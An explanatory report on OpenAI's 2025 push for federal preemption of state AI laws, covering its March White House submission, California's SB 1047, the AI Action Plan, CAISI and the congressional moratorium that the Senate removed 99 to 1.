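# OpenAI's push for federal preemption of state AI laws in 2025

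## What is federal preemption, and why did state AI laws matter to OpenAI?

In March 2025 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, asked the White House for federal preemption of state AI laws, which means that federal law would displace state law on the same matter. It made the request in a 15-page letter (the March submission) about a policy document that the Trump administration was preparing and published that July as "America's AI Action Plan". In the same months Congress debated a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. OpenAI later came to back state safety laws and to ask Congress for mandatory national rules.

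Congress had passed no general statute on AI, and state legislatures were writing their own. Critics called the result a patchwork, meaning that many differing state laws applied to one company at once.

### How federal law displaces state law

Each state has broad authority, known as the police power, to make laws for the health, safety and welfare of its residents. Congress, by contrast, can legislate only where the Constitution gives it a power. For AI, the obvious one is the Commerce Clause, which lets Congress regulate trade between the states. If a federal statute conflicts with a state law, the federal statute prevails under the Supremacy Clause in Article VI. Better Balance's *An Introduction to Federal Preemption* (2017), a primer from a legal advocacy group, describes the clause as essentially a choice-of-law rule. The clause gives the federal government no new power and applies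 only when there is a valid federal law.

Federal preemption can be express or implied, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023). It is express when a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law. It is implied when courts infer the displacement, for instance because Congress meant to regulate an entire field by itself.

Express preemption is the kind that matters here. Under a typical clause, from the Telecommunications Act of 1996, no state or local requirement may "prohibit or have the effect of prohibiting" any entity from providing telecommunications services. If a city rule keeps a phone company out, the company can challenge it in court, and the outcome depends almost entirely on the clause's wording. If the clause covers the rule, the city cannot enforce it, however sensible it may be. Where the wording is unclear, courts may apply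 a presumption against preemption and read the clause narrowly, although Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, note that lawyers dispute whether the presumption should apply in express cases at all.

Congress can preempt state rules without replacing them with a federal one. Frazier and Thierer, who favor preemption, cite the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred certain state and local taxes on internet access and online commerce without creating a federal tax. A company calling for "preemption" of state AI laws might therefore mean either a national standard that replaces state standards or a bar on state standards with nothing new in their place.

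A president cannot preempt state law alone. An executive order is an instruction to the federal executive branch, and a court cannot set aside a state law because of one unless a statute or the Constitution supplies the authority. Agencies can sometimes preempt state law through regulations, but they also need authority from a statute. The White House could therefore support OpenAI's request but not grant it. OpenAI acknowledged this limit in a footnote to its March submission, which says that preemption "will require an act of Congress".

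Such an act is also hard to draft. The lawyer Oliver Roberts supported OpenAI's request in an opinion piece, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025), but saw two obstacles. AI has no agreed definition, so a clause could cover old software or miss new systems. Congress would also have to decide whether to displace every state AI law or only some, such as those on the training and testing of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

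### The state bills of early 2025

OpenAI wrote of "781 and counting" AI-related bills introduced in the states that year. The figure comes from a tracker run by the consulting firm MultiState, as of March 7. MultiState defines "AI-related" broadly, according to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*. Its tally includes task forces to study AI, budget items to attract investment, and bills on self-driving cars and facial recognition. Some of the bills would help AI companies.

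A figure of 893 bills also circulated in March. It probably reflects a later date rather than a different method, because MultiState's weekly count was rising fast. MultiState's *The AI Balancing Act* reported 835 bills in mid-March, and its *Texas AI Bill 2.0* reported 902 about a week later. Byte Back's *2025 by the numbers* (2025) used a narrower definition and counted 459 bills in 45 states as of March 23, about half of MultiState's total at the time.

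It is also unclear whether all 781 were state bills. Press reports compared the figure with 743 bills for the whole of 2024. That total evidently included federal bills, since MultiState's own record for 2024 shows 635 bills in the states and 107 in Congress, or 742 in all. The 781 may include federal bills too, but the difference would be small because most of the bills were certainly state ones. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said on a podcast at the start of April, when the count had passed 900, that most were state bills (Frazier, Thierer and Patja, 2025, *Adam Thierer on the AI Regulatory Landscape*).

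The bills' contents are more informative than their number. *The State of State AI*, a Future of Privacy Forum report (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), counts 210 bills in 42 states through September 2025 that could directly or indirectly affect private companies. It excludes bills that mention AI only in passing, changes to criminal law, and bills on several subjects such as elections. The table shows the share for each type of bill, with examples from that year.

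| Kind of bill | Example | Share of the 210 bills |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | South Dakota SB 164: no deepfakes intended to injure a candidate within 90 days of an election, unless they carry a disclaimer | No separate category |
| Discrimination and other high-risk decisions | Virginia HB 2094: impact assessments, and a right to appeal adverse decisions (the governor vetoed it) | 11.7% |
| Chatbots | New York A 6767: warnings to users of AI companions at the outset and every three hours | 3.8% |
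| Frontier models | New York's RAISE Act: a yearly outside inspection of the companies that build the largest models | 2.9% |

The 2.9 percent share is about six bills. Gluck and colleagues put another 5.4 percent in an "AI safety" category, which covers measures such as safety testing and whistleblower protection. Even with those added, fewer than one in ten of the bills that touched industry dealt with the risks of advanced models. In a supplement, they also sorted 1,033 bills listed by the National Conference of State Legislatures and found that about 70 percent placed no obligation on industry.

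Most bills also fail, so the count of 781 bills was close to useless as a measure of the burden on OpenAI. MultiState counted 1,208 state AI bills by the end of 2025, of which 145 became law. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), arguing against the Trump administration's case for preemption, found that only 26 of the year's new laws directly regulated AI companies.

The better argument for preemption holds even if only a few states pass AI laws. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *1,000 AI Bills*, pointed out that if even a handful of states copied the RAISE Act, AI developers would need different auditors in different states, each checking different things. State bills did differ on such details. By July, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), both New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 would have made developers report serious safety incidents, but New York allowed 72 hours and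 California fifteen days. A company could comply with both by always meeting the shorter deadline, but conflicting audit standards would be harder to reconcile. A single demanding law in a state as large as California, which nearly enacted one in 2024, could also set the rules for the whole country.

### SB 1047 and OpenAI's earlier positions

SB 1047, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10^26 computing operations. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol, protect the model against theft and build in a way to shut it down completely. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill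 forbade release if the risk was unreasonable. It also required yearly outside audits from 2026 and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours, and it let the state's attorney general seek civil penalties from developers whose models caused harm.

OpenAI opposed the bill in an August 2024 letter to Wiener from its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. Kwon argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He also argued that because rules for frontier models affect national security, the federal government should set a single policy to replace a patchwork of state laws. Wiener answered that Kwon had not criticized any specific provision, and that companies could not avoid the bill by leaving California because it applied to any company doing business there. He agreed that Congress would ideally handle the matter but doubted that it would.

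Others attacked the bill's substance. Roberts wrote that it tied liability to ambiguous and underdeveloped testing standards, and eight Democratic members of Congress urged the governor, Gavin Newsom, to veto it. Newsom did so on September 29, 2024, saying that the bill singled out models by size and cost, when a smaller model in a sensitive setting might be just as dangerous. Another bill remained possible, because Newsom still saw a role for states and wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress failed to act. He then convened a group of experts, whose draft report appeared the week after OpenAI's March submission. MultiState reported that the draft emphasized transparency, outside verification, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

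OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 looked odd given what its chief executive had told the US Senate a year earlier. On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman proposed to a Judiciary subcommittee that Congress create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability and revoke licenses when necessary. He also wanted safety standards and independent audits. SB 1047 was milder than Altman's proposal in that it didn't require a license.

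On the day OpenAI sent its March submission, the journalist David Meyer wrote in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* (2025) that Altman had "begged for AI regulation many times" and that the company now wanted protection from state bills. The contrast is fair, but it combines the question of which government should make the rules with the question of whether companies should have to obey them. OpenAI had been fairly steady on the first question. Altman asked for a federal licensing agency in 2023, and Kwon asked for federal policy in 2024. The company's position shifted on the second question, because the license Altman proposed in 2023 was compulsory and the federal partnership OpenAI proposed in March 2025 was voluntary.

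OpenAI's Economic Blueprint, a set of policy proposals from January 2025, came between the two. The March submission says its proposals derive from the Blueprint, except those on copyright, which update it. It also restates the Blueprint's principles, including that developers and users should be free to work with AI as they see fit "in exchange for following clear, common-sense technical standards", and should be held accountable when they do not. The restated principle does not specify whether the federal government or the states would write the standards. The March preemption proposal would give that role to the federal government for frontier model security.

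### The White House request for comments

The occasion for that proposal was Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which President Trump signed on January 23, 2025, in his first week back in office. The order made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI and gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. On February 6, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what the plan should contain. It had received 8,755 replies by the close of the comment period on March 15, according to the law firm Mintz's *Trump Administration Receives 8,755 Comments for AI Action Plan*.

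Several other companies and industry groups also raised the issue of state laws and asked for a single federal approach. IAPP's *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan* noted that they often cited MultiState's count of nearly 800 bills. An organization of state legislators disagreed, telling the White House that states had built up expertise that government otherwise lacked and that their laws could serve as models for federal ones. A bipartisan House task force on AI had already listed preemption in December 2024 as a tool that Congress could use.

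Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, signed the company's reply. He ran its dealings with governments and had earlier worked in the Clinton White House and at Airbnb. He also explained the proposal to reporters in an interview that Insurance Journal (2025) carried the same day, so press accounts of what OpenAI "wanted" often blend the letter's text with his comments. The letter itself cites SB 1047, a bill that had failed almost six months earlier, as its example of the state laws that companies needed protection from.

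The main events of 2025 followed within little more than four months:

- **March 13:** OpenAI sends its March submission to the White House.
- **May 22:** The House of Representatives passes a budget bill that contains the ten-year moratorium.
- **July 1:** The Senate votes 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.
- **July 23:** The White House publishes the AI Action Plan.

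## What did OpenAI ask for in March 2025, and how much of it did the AI Action Plan adopt?

OpenAI made its request about state laws in the first chapter of the March submission, "Preemption: Ensuring the Freedom to Innovate", which is little more than a page long. In the other four chapters, it asked for export controls that spread American AI abroad while keeping advanced chips from China, a copyright policy that lets companies train models on copyrighted works, government help with financing and permits for data centers and power, and faster adoption of AI by federal agencies.

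### The proposed exchange

In the preemption chapter, Lehane (2025) proposed a "tightly-scoped framework for voluntary partnership" on national security. The government would receive "learnings and access, where appropriate", and companies would get relief from state AI rules. The Commerce Department and the White House's AI czar would oversee the framework, perhaps by "reimagining" the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up inside the department. Companies would have a single "front door" to the federal government. For example, a developer that found its model could help someone make a pathogen could go to one office, which would bring in experts from across the government.

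The framework would empower the government to do six things:

1. Work with companies of any size, if they wished, to stay informed about AI's risks and about capabilities useful to the country. This could include testing on secure federal premises.
2. Compare American AI with that of rival countries, and check foreign models for back doors and malign influence.
3. Coordinate technical standards for evaluating frontier models and safeguarding them from national security risks.
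4. Give companies tools and classified intelligence about threats such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and Chinese economic espionage.
5. Reward companies for taking part, with an easier path to government contracts, protection for the information they share and fewer barriers to their internal work on national security.
6. Guarantee that state legislation does not undermine America's lead in AI. Start-ups would get a sandbox (a setting in which to try out products under relaxed rules), and participating companies would get "liability protections including preemption" of some state regulations.

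The letter is far more specific about what companies would receive than about what they would give. It sets no minimum level of access, no duty to test a model before release and no duty to fix problems that testing reveals. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025) described companies as getting relief in exchange for voluntary access to their models. That is a natural reading, given the proposal for testing on federal premises, but "access" could mean anything from early access to an unreleased model to ordinary use of a finished one, so a company might have qualified for protection by sharing very little.

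The protection was also unusual because it would have applied only to developers that joined a federal program, whereas a preemption clause normally displaces a state law for everyone the clause covers. Two developers with similar models could therefore have faced different rules in California. This would have given the government some leverage to demand serious testing as a condition of entry, but OpenAI did not propose that requirement.

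### Which state laws would it have displaced?

At the start of the chapter, OpenAI offered the framework as relief from all 781 proposed bills, but the preemption clause covers only state regulations "that focus on frontier model security", with SB 1047 as the example. Few of the 781 bills were of that kind. Rules on deepfakes, chatbots or discrimination would have stayed in force.

Journalists and commentators focused on different state legislation. The opinion piece in Bloomberg Government warned that preemption could eliminate the pending bills "instantly". *What does OpenAI really want from Trump?*, a report for The Verge (Nguyen, 2025), identified SB 1047 as the law that OpenAI really wanted to stop. The company's own web summary (OpenAI, 2025) did not settle the matter, because it referred only to "overly burdensome state laws" and mentioned neither the bill count nor SB 1047.

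The narrow reading has more support because it is based on the only passage that attaches a legal mechanism to the request, and it fits the phrase "tightly-scoped". But the guarantee about state legislation in the same passage has no such limit, and "liability protections including preemption" implies other protections that OpenAI did not identify. A bill based on either reading could therefore be defended from the text of this page.

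OpenAI's footnote on Congress covers "existing or prospective state laws". It attracted new attention in December 2025, when President Trump promised an executive order to preempt state AI laws and a National Law Review commentary argued that OpenAI might already have undermined the order's legal foundation.

### The argument from China

OpenAI's main reason for preemption was competition with China. Lehane listed American state regulation as one of China's four advantages, along with its government's power to marshal resources, its Belt and Road infrastructure program and its disregard for copyright. He wrote that states were seeking to pass industry-wide AI laws, some modeled on the European Union's, and that such laws are "easier to enforce with domestic AI companies than PRC-based companies". American developers would therefore bear costs that Chinese developers escaped. The Chinese company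 DeepSeek had already shown with its R1 model that the American lead was narrow.

OpenAI's point that state laws are harder to enforce against Chinese labs is partly right. A state attorney general can sue OpenAI and collect a penalty, but a Chinese lab that offers its model as a free download may have no office or assets in the United States. This puts American companies at a disadvantage mainly when a law imposes duties on developers, as SB 1047 would have. If a state instead bans discriminatory hiring software, an American employer has to comply whether the software runs on a DeepSeek model or an OpenAI one. OpenAI complained about industry-wide laws modeled on Europe's, a description that fits bills on high-risk decisions, such as Virginia's HB 2094, better than it fits SB 1047. Yet the operative clause of OpenAI's proposal would not have preempted those bills.

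The argument would also count equally against federal regulation, since federal rules would be easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones too. To justify preemption, OpenAI needed the separate claim that complying with many sets of rules costs more than complying with one.

OpenAI also did not estimate how much state laws would cost a frontier developer or slow it down. DeepSeek's progress is not evidence on this question, because SB 1047 never took effect. Some of the bill's provisions might have helped against China. It would have required developers to protect their models from theft, and OpenAI's letter lists Chinese economic espionage among the threats that companies needed federal help with.

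Others doubted that China was the real motive. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* argued that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek to justify policies they had sought before anyone had heard of it. The column's author disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. The column's example for OpenAI was copyright, but the timing fits preemption too, because in August 2024, before OpenAI could cite DeepSeek, Kwon had asked for a single federal policy in place of state rules. Dean Ball, then a researcher at the libertarian Mercatus Center, told Nguyen that nearly everyone working on policy in Washington saw China as "a good way to get people to pay attention". These doubts are about OpenAI's motive, and its argument about China could still be right.

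### What would have replaced the state laws?

Ball, who said he had thought about the issue a lot, told Nguyen that the proposal "confuses me a little bit". Nguyen explained that OpenAI wanted federal law to override state law but had proposed no national framework to replace state law. OpenAI did not respond to her request for comment. Fortune (2025) likewise observed that the voluntary framework "would not set rules".

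The objection is strong. OpenAI did propose technical standards, but following them would have been voluntary. A company inside OpenAI's framework would have been free of duties like SB 1047's audits and incident reports, and the government would have learned only what the company chose to share. The public might have learned even less, since OpenAI wanted strong protections for shared information. The states lost revenue when Congress barred some state internet taxes and put nothing in their place, but under OpenAI's proposal they would have lost safety rules.

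OpenAI came closest to an answer seven months later, in a second filing to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Lehane (2025) wrote that national standards for frontier models were "still nascent" and that federal regulations should not outpace consensus-based standards. This is a coherent reason to delay mandatory state or federal rules, but it doesn't explain why developers should be protected from liability in the meantime.

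### What Google and Anthropic asked for

Google and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, also explicitly supported preemption, according to a comparison of the main submissions by Just Security, an online law and policy journal. Google wanted the federal government to preempt "a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development", as TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan* reported. In the passages that Just Security quoted, Google referred to a "unified national framework" for frontier models and did not make preemption conditional on cooperating with the government. The Business Roundtable came closer to meeting Ball's objection by asking for federal AI legislation that would protect consumers as well as preempt state law.

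Anthropic emphasized federal testing. It urged the government to keep the AI Safety Institute and give it statutory authority, and Just Security did not list Anthropic among the supporters of preemption. All three AI companies thus wanted the federal government to understand frontier models better, but only OpenAI asked for relief from state law in return for helping it do so.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

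When OpenAI suggested "reimagining" the AI Safety Institute, it was unclear how much of the institute would survive. Fortune reported that the Trump administration had gutted it through mass firings. On June 3, 2025, however, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the center would be the industry's "primary point of contact within the U.S. Government" for testing and collaborative research. It would sign voluntary agreements with developers, evaluate models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and examine foreign models for back doors.

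Lutnick presented the change as a break with the past, complaining that "censorship and regulations" had been justified as national security. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a post for an advocacy group, MacKenzie saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name. Either way, seven weeks before the AI Action Plan appeared, OpenAI had something close to the federal point of contact it had asked for. It still had no relief from state law, which the Commerce Department had no power to grant.

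### The AI Action Plan, item by item

The AI Action Plan is a set of recommendations to federal agencies. McDermott's *White House releases 'America's AI Action Plan'* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes the plan's policy goals as nonbinding, so even where the plan matches OpenAI's request, an agency still had to act. The table compares the request with the plan's text from AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an archive copy.

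| OpenAI's request | AI Action Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing with developers | CAISI evaluates frontier systems for security risks in partnership with their developers | Granted |
| Comparison with foreign AI | CAISI assesses American and rival systems, including for back doors | Granted |
| Standards for frontier model security | CAISI and security agencies build and update evaluations; new standards for high-security data centers | Granted in part |
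| Classified threat intelligence for companies | A center for sharing AI threat information across critical infrastructure; joint work with developers on security | Weakened |
| Easier contracts, protection of shared information | Simpler purchasing, but nothing to protect what companies share | Granted in part |
| Sandbox for start-ups | Sandboxes for start-ups, researchers and established companies | Granted |
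| Single front door | Many tasks for CAISI, with defense, homeland security and intelligence agencies leading others | Weakened |
| Liability protection and preemption | No such recommendation | Left out |

The White House also added a condition on federal contracts that OpenAI had not requested. Under the plan, agencies should buy a large language model only if its developer keeps it objective and free of "top-down ideological bias". A company seeking easier access to federal contracts would therefore face a new test of its models' content.

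On state law, the plan makes a complaint much like OpenAI's, that AI is too important to "smother in bureaucracy", whether state or federal, but it recommends different remedies. Under one of them, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal spending, would work with agencies that have discretionary AI funding so that they consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when making awards. The agencies would limit funding if the state's rules might make the award less effective.

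Under the AI Action Plan, for example, a federal agency could give a state a smaller grant for an AI research center if the state's strict AI law might hinder the project. The law would remain in force, and OpenAI would still have to obey it unless legislators repealed or softened it to protect the funding. OpenAI's preemption chapter does not propose tying grants to state AI laws. Axios' *White House releases AI action plan* (2025) traced the idea to Senator Ted Cruz's failed attempt to restrain state AI laws through the budget bill.

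The other remedy was for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, radio and television services, to evaluate whether state AI regulations interfere with its duties under the Communications Act of 1934. Another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, read this as implicitly suggesting that the FCC might go on to preemptive regulation or litigation (*White House Releases America's AI Action Plan*, 2025). The review was the closest the plan came to preemption, but it was still far from it, because the FCC would first have to find interference and then persuade a court that a communications statute gave it power over matters such as safety audits of AI models. FCC chairman Brendan Carr welcomed the plan in an agency statement that did not mention state laws.

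In the plan, the White House also said that the federal government should leave states free to pass "prudent laws" that do not hold back innovation too much. This falls well short of the guarantee OpenAI wanted, because it accepts that some state AI laws are legitimate. It is hard to judge how much this protects the states, since the plan defines neither "prudent" nor "burdensome" and leaves the initial decision to federal agencies.

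The plan could put pressure on states, but it could not suspend any state law. OpenAI needed the White House to ask Congress for preemption, and none of the plan's recommended actions did that. Both critics and supporters made the plan sound stronger than its text. The ACLU said that it thwarted Congress's decision not to preempt state laws, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce praised it for "fixing" a landscape of conflicting state laws.

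The overlap between the two documents is weak evidence that OpenAI shaped the plan. The closest match is the work on foreign models, where the plan repeats the Commerce Department's June statement almost word for word. The department may have drawn on OpenAI's letter, another submission or its own earlier work. Both documents use the phrase "front door," but in the plan it describes an online portal to restricted government data. Other organizations, including Anthropic and an association of wholesalers, also saw their own ideas in the plan.

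Ball, who had found OpenAI's proposal confusing in March, had joined the Office of Science and Technology Policy and was the plan's primary staff drafter, according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*. Hyperdimensional's *America's AI Action Plan*, his newsletter post on the plan's release, mentions the questions that "we set about to answer" and lists Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio as the official authors. It would be rash to conclude that Ball kept preemption out of the plan or that OpenAI was responsible for CAISI's role in it.

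### OpenAI's reaction

OpenAI's public response to the plan in July was brief and positive. Lehane wrote on LinkedIn that it would "fuel growth, opportunity, and innovation for everyone, everywhere", according to an article excerpted in the AI Now Institute's *Trump's Big Beautiful L.L.M*. The company did not return the reporter's request for comment. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), a long list of endorsements, includes Meta, xAI and Anthropic but not OpenAI.

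Anthropic disagreed more openly. Its *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* praised the plan's support for CAISI and said the company would ideally like a single national transparency standard, but opposed stopping states from protecting their citizens if the federal government failed to act. The White House quoted the praise but left out the objection.

OpenAI's October 27 filing gives a better idea of what the company thought it had not yet received. Lehane wrote that OpenAI was "pleased" with the plan's recognition of AI's importance to the national interest, and he devoted most of the document to energy, manufacturing and worker training. Near the end, he again asked for preemption, writing that the administration should work with Congress to protect companies that partner with CAISI from state laws on "frontier model security and safety". He also asked for CAISI to have more staff and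 technical resources, and for the sensitive technical data that companies gave it to be exempt from public records requests.

The October version was clearer than the one in March. Lehane dropped the count of bills, moved the role of Congress from a footnote into the main text and made partnership with CAISI an explicit condition. He also described states as "laboratories for democracy" that could try out policies on child safety, AI education and workforce development. This resolves much of the doubt about scope in favor of the narrow reading, at least for OpenAI's position by October. But the request had also grown to cover laws on frontier model "safety" as well as security, which would probably have included SB 53, which California had enacted the month before.

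## Did OpenAI support the moratorium that the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1?

OpenAI supported the moratorium's aim but does not appear to have formally endorsed the measure. While Congress was considering it, the company's executives publicly argued for a single federal approach instead of a patchwork of state laws. They do not seem to have asked senators to vote for the ten-year ban, which was much broader than the protection OpenAI had requested in March.

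### The House text

The moratorium was part of the One Big Beautiful Bill, the Republican budget bill that the House passed by one vote. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to the text quoted in *The war is on for Congress' AI law ban* (Field, 2025). States could still have passed AI laws, but they could not have enforced those laws or the ones they already had.

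The House's moratorium had exceptions for measures that promote innovation, generally applicable laws and provisions that carry criminal penalties, according to the *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that opposed the moratorium. The Markup's *Congress Moves to Cut Off States' AI Regulations* (2025) adds laws meant to make government more efficient. A state could still have prosecuted someone who used a chatbot to commit fraud, because fraud is illegal by any means, but it could not have enforced a rule written specifically for chatbots unless another exception applied.

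It was hard to tell which laws the moratorium would cover, since "automated decision systems" can include much older software. Steve Elkins, who wrote Minnesota's privacy law, expected the moratorium to block its provisions on profiling, although they never mention AI. Collin Walke, a former Oklahoma legislator who had worked on a privacy bill there, thought existing privacy laws would not be affected. Both spoke to the privacy association IAPP for its article *How proposed AI enforcement moratorium cuts into US state-level powers*.

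### The Senate rewrite and the five-year compromise

Republicans used a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority, whereas most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. However, the Byrd rule keeps provisions that are mainly about policy rather than money out of such a bill. A plain ban on enforcing state laws had little to do with the budget, so the rule would probably have excluded it.

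Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore tied the ban to federal broadband money. Under the text his committee released on June 5, states that regulated AI would lose subsidies from a $42.5 billion program for extending internet access, to which the bill would add $500 million. The drafters also renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause".

On June 21 the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on whether provisions satisfy the Byrd rule, surprised both sides by accepting the rewrite. She reopened the question five days later, and the drafters then clarified that a state would put no funding at risk unless it took some of the new $500 million. Accounts differ on how much funding a state would have risked by taking that money. The law firm Goodwin (2025) wrote that only the new money depended on compliance. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations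 for a Decade*, an investigation of the lobbying, concluded that the state could lose its share of the whole $42.5 billion.

The offer would have been hardest for small rural states to refuse. According to Obsolete, Montana's broadband money equaled 22 percent of its state budget, compared with 0.3 percent for New York. New York could have turned down the new money and kept its laws. That option would have made the Senate version much less useful to OpenAI than the House version, because the most demanding frontier bills came from New York and California.

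Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, objected that the pause would undo state protections for children and musicians. At the end of June she and Cruz agreed on a five-year version. It exempted state laws on unfair or deceptive practices, children's online safety, and the use of a person's name, image or likeness, unless they placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A company sued under a child-safety law could have argued that complying cost too much, and a court would have had to decide what "undue" meant. In an open letter, 140 advocacy groups warned that large technology companies could use this test to challenge nearly any state law (Perrigo and Chow, 2025, *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation*). Blackburn soon abandoned the deal.

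### The vote of July 1

Blackburn then offered an amendment to remove the moratorium, together with the Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey and the Republican Susan Collins. The Senate adopted it by 99 votes to 1 after four in the morning, during a 27-hour session of votes on the budget bill. Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, cast the only vote against it, and a person with knowledge of the matter told Perrigo and Chow that his vote may have been a mistake.

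The 99–1 vote greatly overstates how far senators agreed. Republicans had dropped the moratorium once they saw that they lacked the votes, and by then its supporters gained nothing by voting to keep it. Even Cruz, who had spent weeks trying to save it, voted to remove it. If every Democrat opposed it, four Republicans were enough to defeat it. Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul had reportedly already asked their leader to take it out, and Collins was the fourth Republican opponent. The outcome may therefore have depended on only a few senators.

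Not all of the moratorium's opponents objected to preemption in principle. Blackburn said that states should keep their laws until Congress passed "federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and online privacy. Alvarez (2025) noted in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* that House Republican leaders were reportedly considering preemption again by November.

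### What OpenAI's executives said

The best evidence of OpenAI's position is Altman's testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee on May 8, two weeks before the House vote. According to the committee's official record, *Winning the AI Race* (2025), Senator Cynthia Lummis asked him how a patchwork of state laws would affect American competitiveness. Altman replied that it would be "quite bad" and that he found it hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation". He wanted a single, light-touch federal framework.

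At the end of the hearing, Cruz asked the witnesses whether they would support "a 10-year learning period" on comprehensive state regulation "or some form of Federal preemption". Altman said he was not sure what a learning period meant, but one light-touch federal approach "sounds great to me". His answer clearly supported preemption but gave much weaker support to a moratorium, because Cruz had put both options in one question and Altman endorsed a federal approach, which the moratorium did not include. He had also told Senator Brian Schatz that self-regulation was not sufficient, though he feared that policy could easily go too far.

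Blackburn, Cantwell and Markey sent Altman written questions after the hearing. None of them asked about the moratorium, and he did not raise it in his answers.

Altman returned to the subject in late June, a week before the Senate vote, at a live recording of the podcast *Hard Fork*. He said that some regulation was still necessary but that a patchwork across the states "would probably be a real mess". He preferred adaptable rules aimed at risky capabilities. He also said "jaded" was almost the right word for how he felt about policymakers' ability to keep up with the technology, according to *Sam Altman upstages the critics*, a Platformer column by one of the interviewers. That complaint applies to Congress at least as much as to the states, so it does little to support a federal framework.

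Lehane, another OpenAI official, posted in support of preemption on LinkedIn that same week, Obsolete reported. The timing suggests he wanted to help the moratorium, but he may have been supporting OpenAI's own preemption proposal. Ben Rossen, an OpenAI lawyer, discussed the moratorium by name at a conference without taking a side. He called it "a fascinating thing" and said a patchwork of state rules for frontier models would be "really damaging", according to IAPP.

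### Lobbying and press reports

Lobbying disclosures are weaker evidence because companies have to list the bills and subjects they lobbied on but not which side they took. Even an OpenAI filing that named the budget bill would not show whether the company supported the moratorium. *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes*, a report by the political reform group Issue One, covers OpenAI's lobbying along with that of other companies. But it attributes the push for the moratorium to "Big Tech" as a whole, which does not establish what OpenAI's own lobbyists asked for.

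An anonymous consultant to groups opposing the moratorium told Obsolete that Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were the most aggressive opponents of state AI safety rules, and that OpenAI's lobbying was "pretty tame" by comparison. An anonymous lobbyist told Obsolete that the larger companies all wanted the moratorium but avoided asking for it directly because that might look greedy. OpenAI also belonged to TechNet, a trade group that in March had suggested a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models until national standards existed. Membership is weak evidence of support, however, because Anthropic also belonged to TechNet and publicly opposed the congressional moratorium.

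Press reports that list OpenAI as a supporter are the weakest evidence, since they seem to rest largely on the March submission. Field counted Altman among the leaders who thought the moratorium would address the patchwork of state laws, and wrote that OpenAI had "lobbied publicly for a moratorium on state laws", citing SB 1047. OpenAI did cite SB 1047 in March, but it sought preemption for companies that joined a federal partnership. Perrigo and Chow wrote more carefully that OpenAI and Google had "previously argued in support of blocking states from regulating AI".

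The evidence suggests that OpenAI supported preemption and did not publicly object to the moratorium, but it does not show that OpenAI declared support for the moratorium itself.

### How the moratorium differed from OpenAI's request

The table applies each proposal to three kinds of state law. New York's governor signed a state budget in May that included a section on AI companions, and the legislature passed the RAISE Act in June, according to MultiState's *Congress' Plan to Break Up the Patchwork of State AI Laws* (2025). Colorado's law on high-risk AI covers hiring and other decisions.

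| State law | House moratorium | Five-year compromise, in states that took the money | March submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety (New York's RAISE Act) | Blocked for every developer | Blocked | Displaced for companies in the federal partnership |
| Chatbots and children (New York's AI companion law) | Blocked | Child-safety rules kept if not too burdensome | Kept |
| Discrimination in hiring (Colorado's AI law) | AI-specific duties blocked, general discrimination law kept | Much the same | Kept |

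The moratorium would also have helped many businesses with no connection to frontier models. An employer that used software to screen applicants, or a landlord that used it to set rents, could have avoided state rules on those tools. OpenAI's preemption clause did not cover such businesses.

The House moratorium would have given OpenAI more protection than it had asked for and required nothing from companies in return. In March, OpenAI had proposed that companies work with the federal government first, though it left the terms vague. Lehane told reporters that part of the incentive for joining should be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff", according to Insurance Journal. The moratorium would have removed that incentive, because a developer that shared nothing with the government would have received the same relief as one that opened its models to testing.

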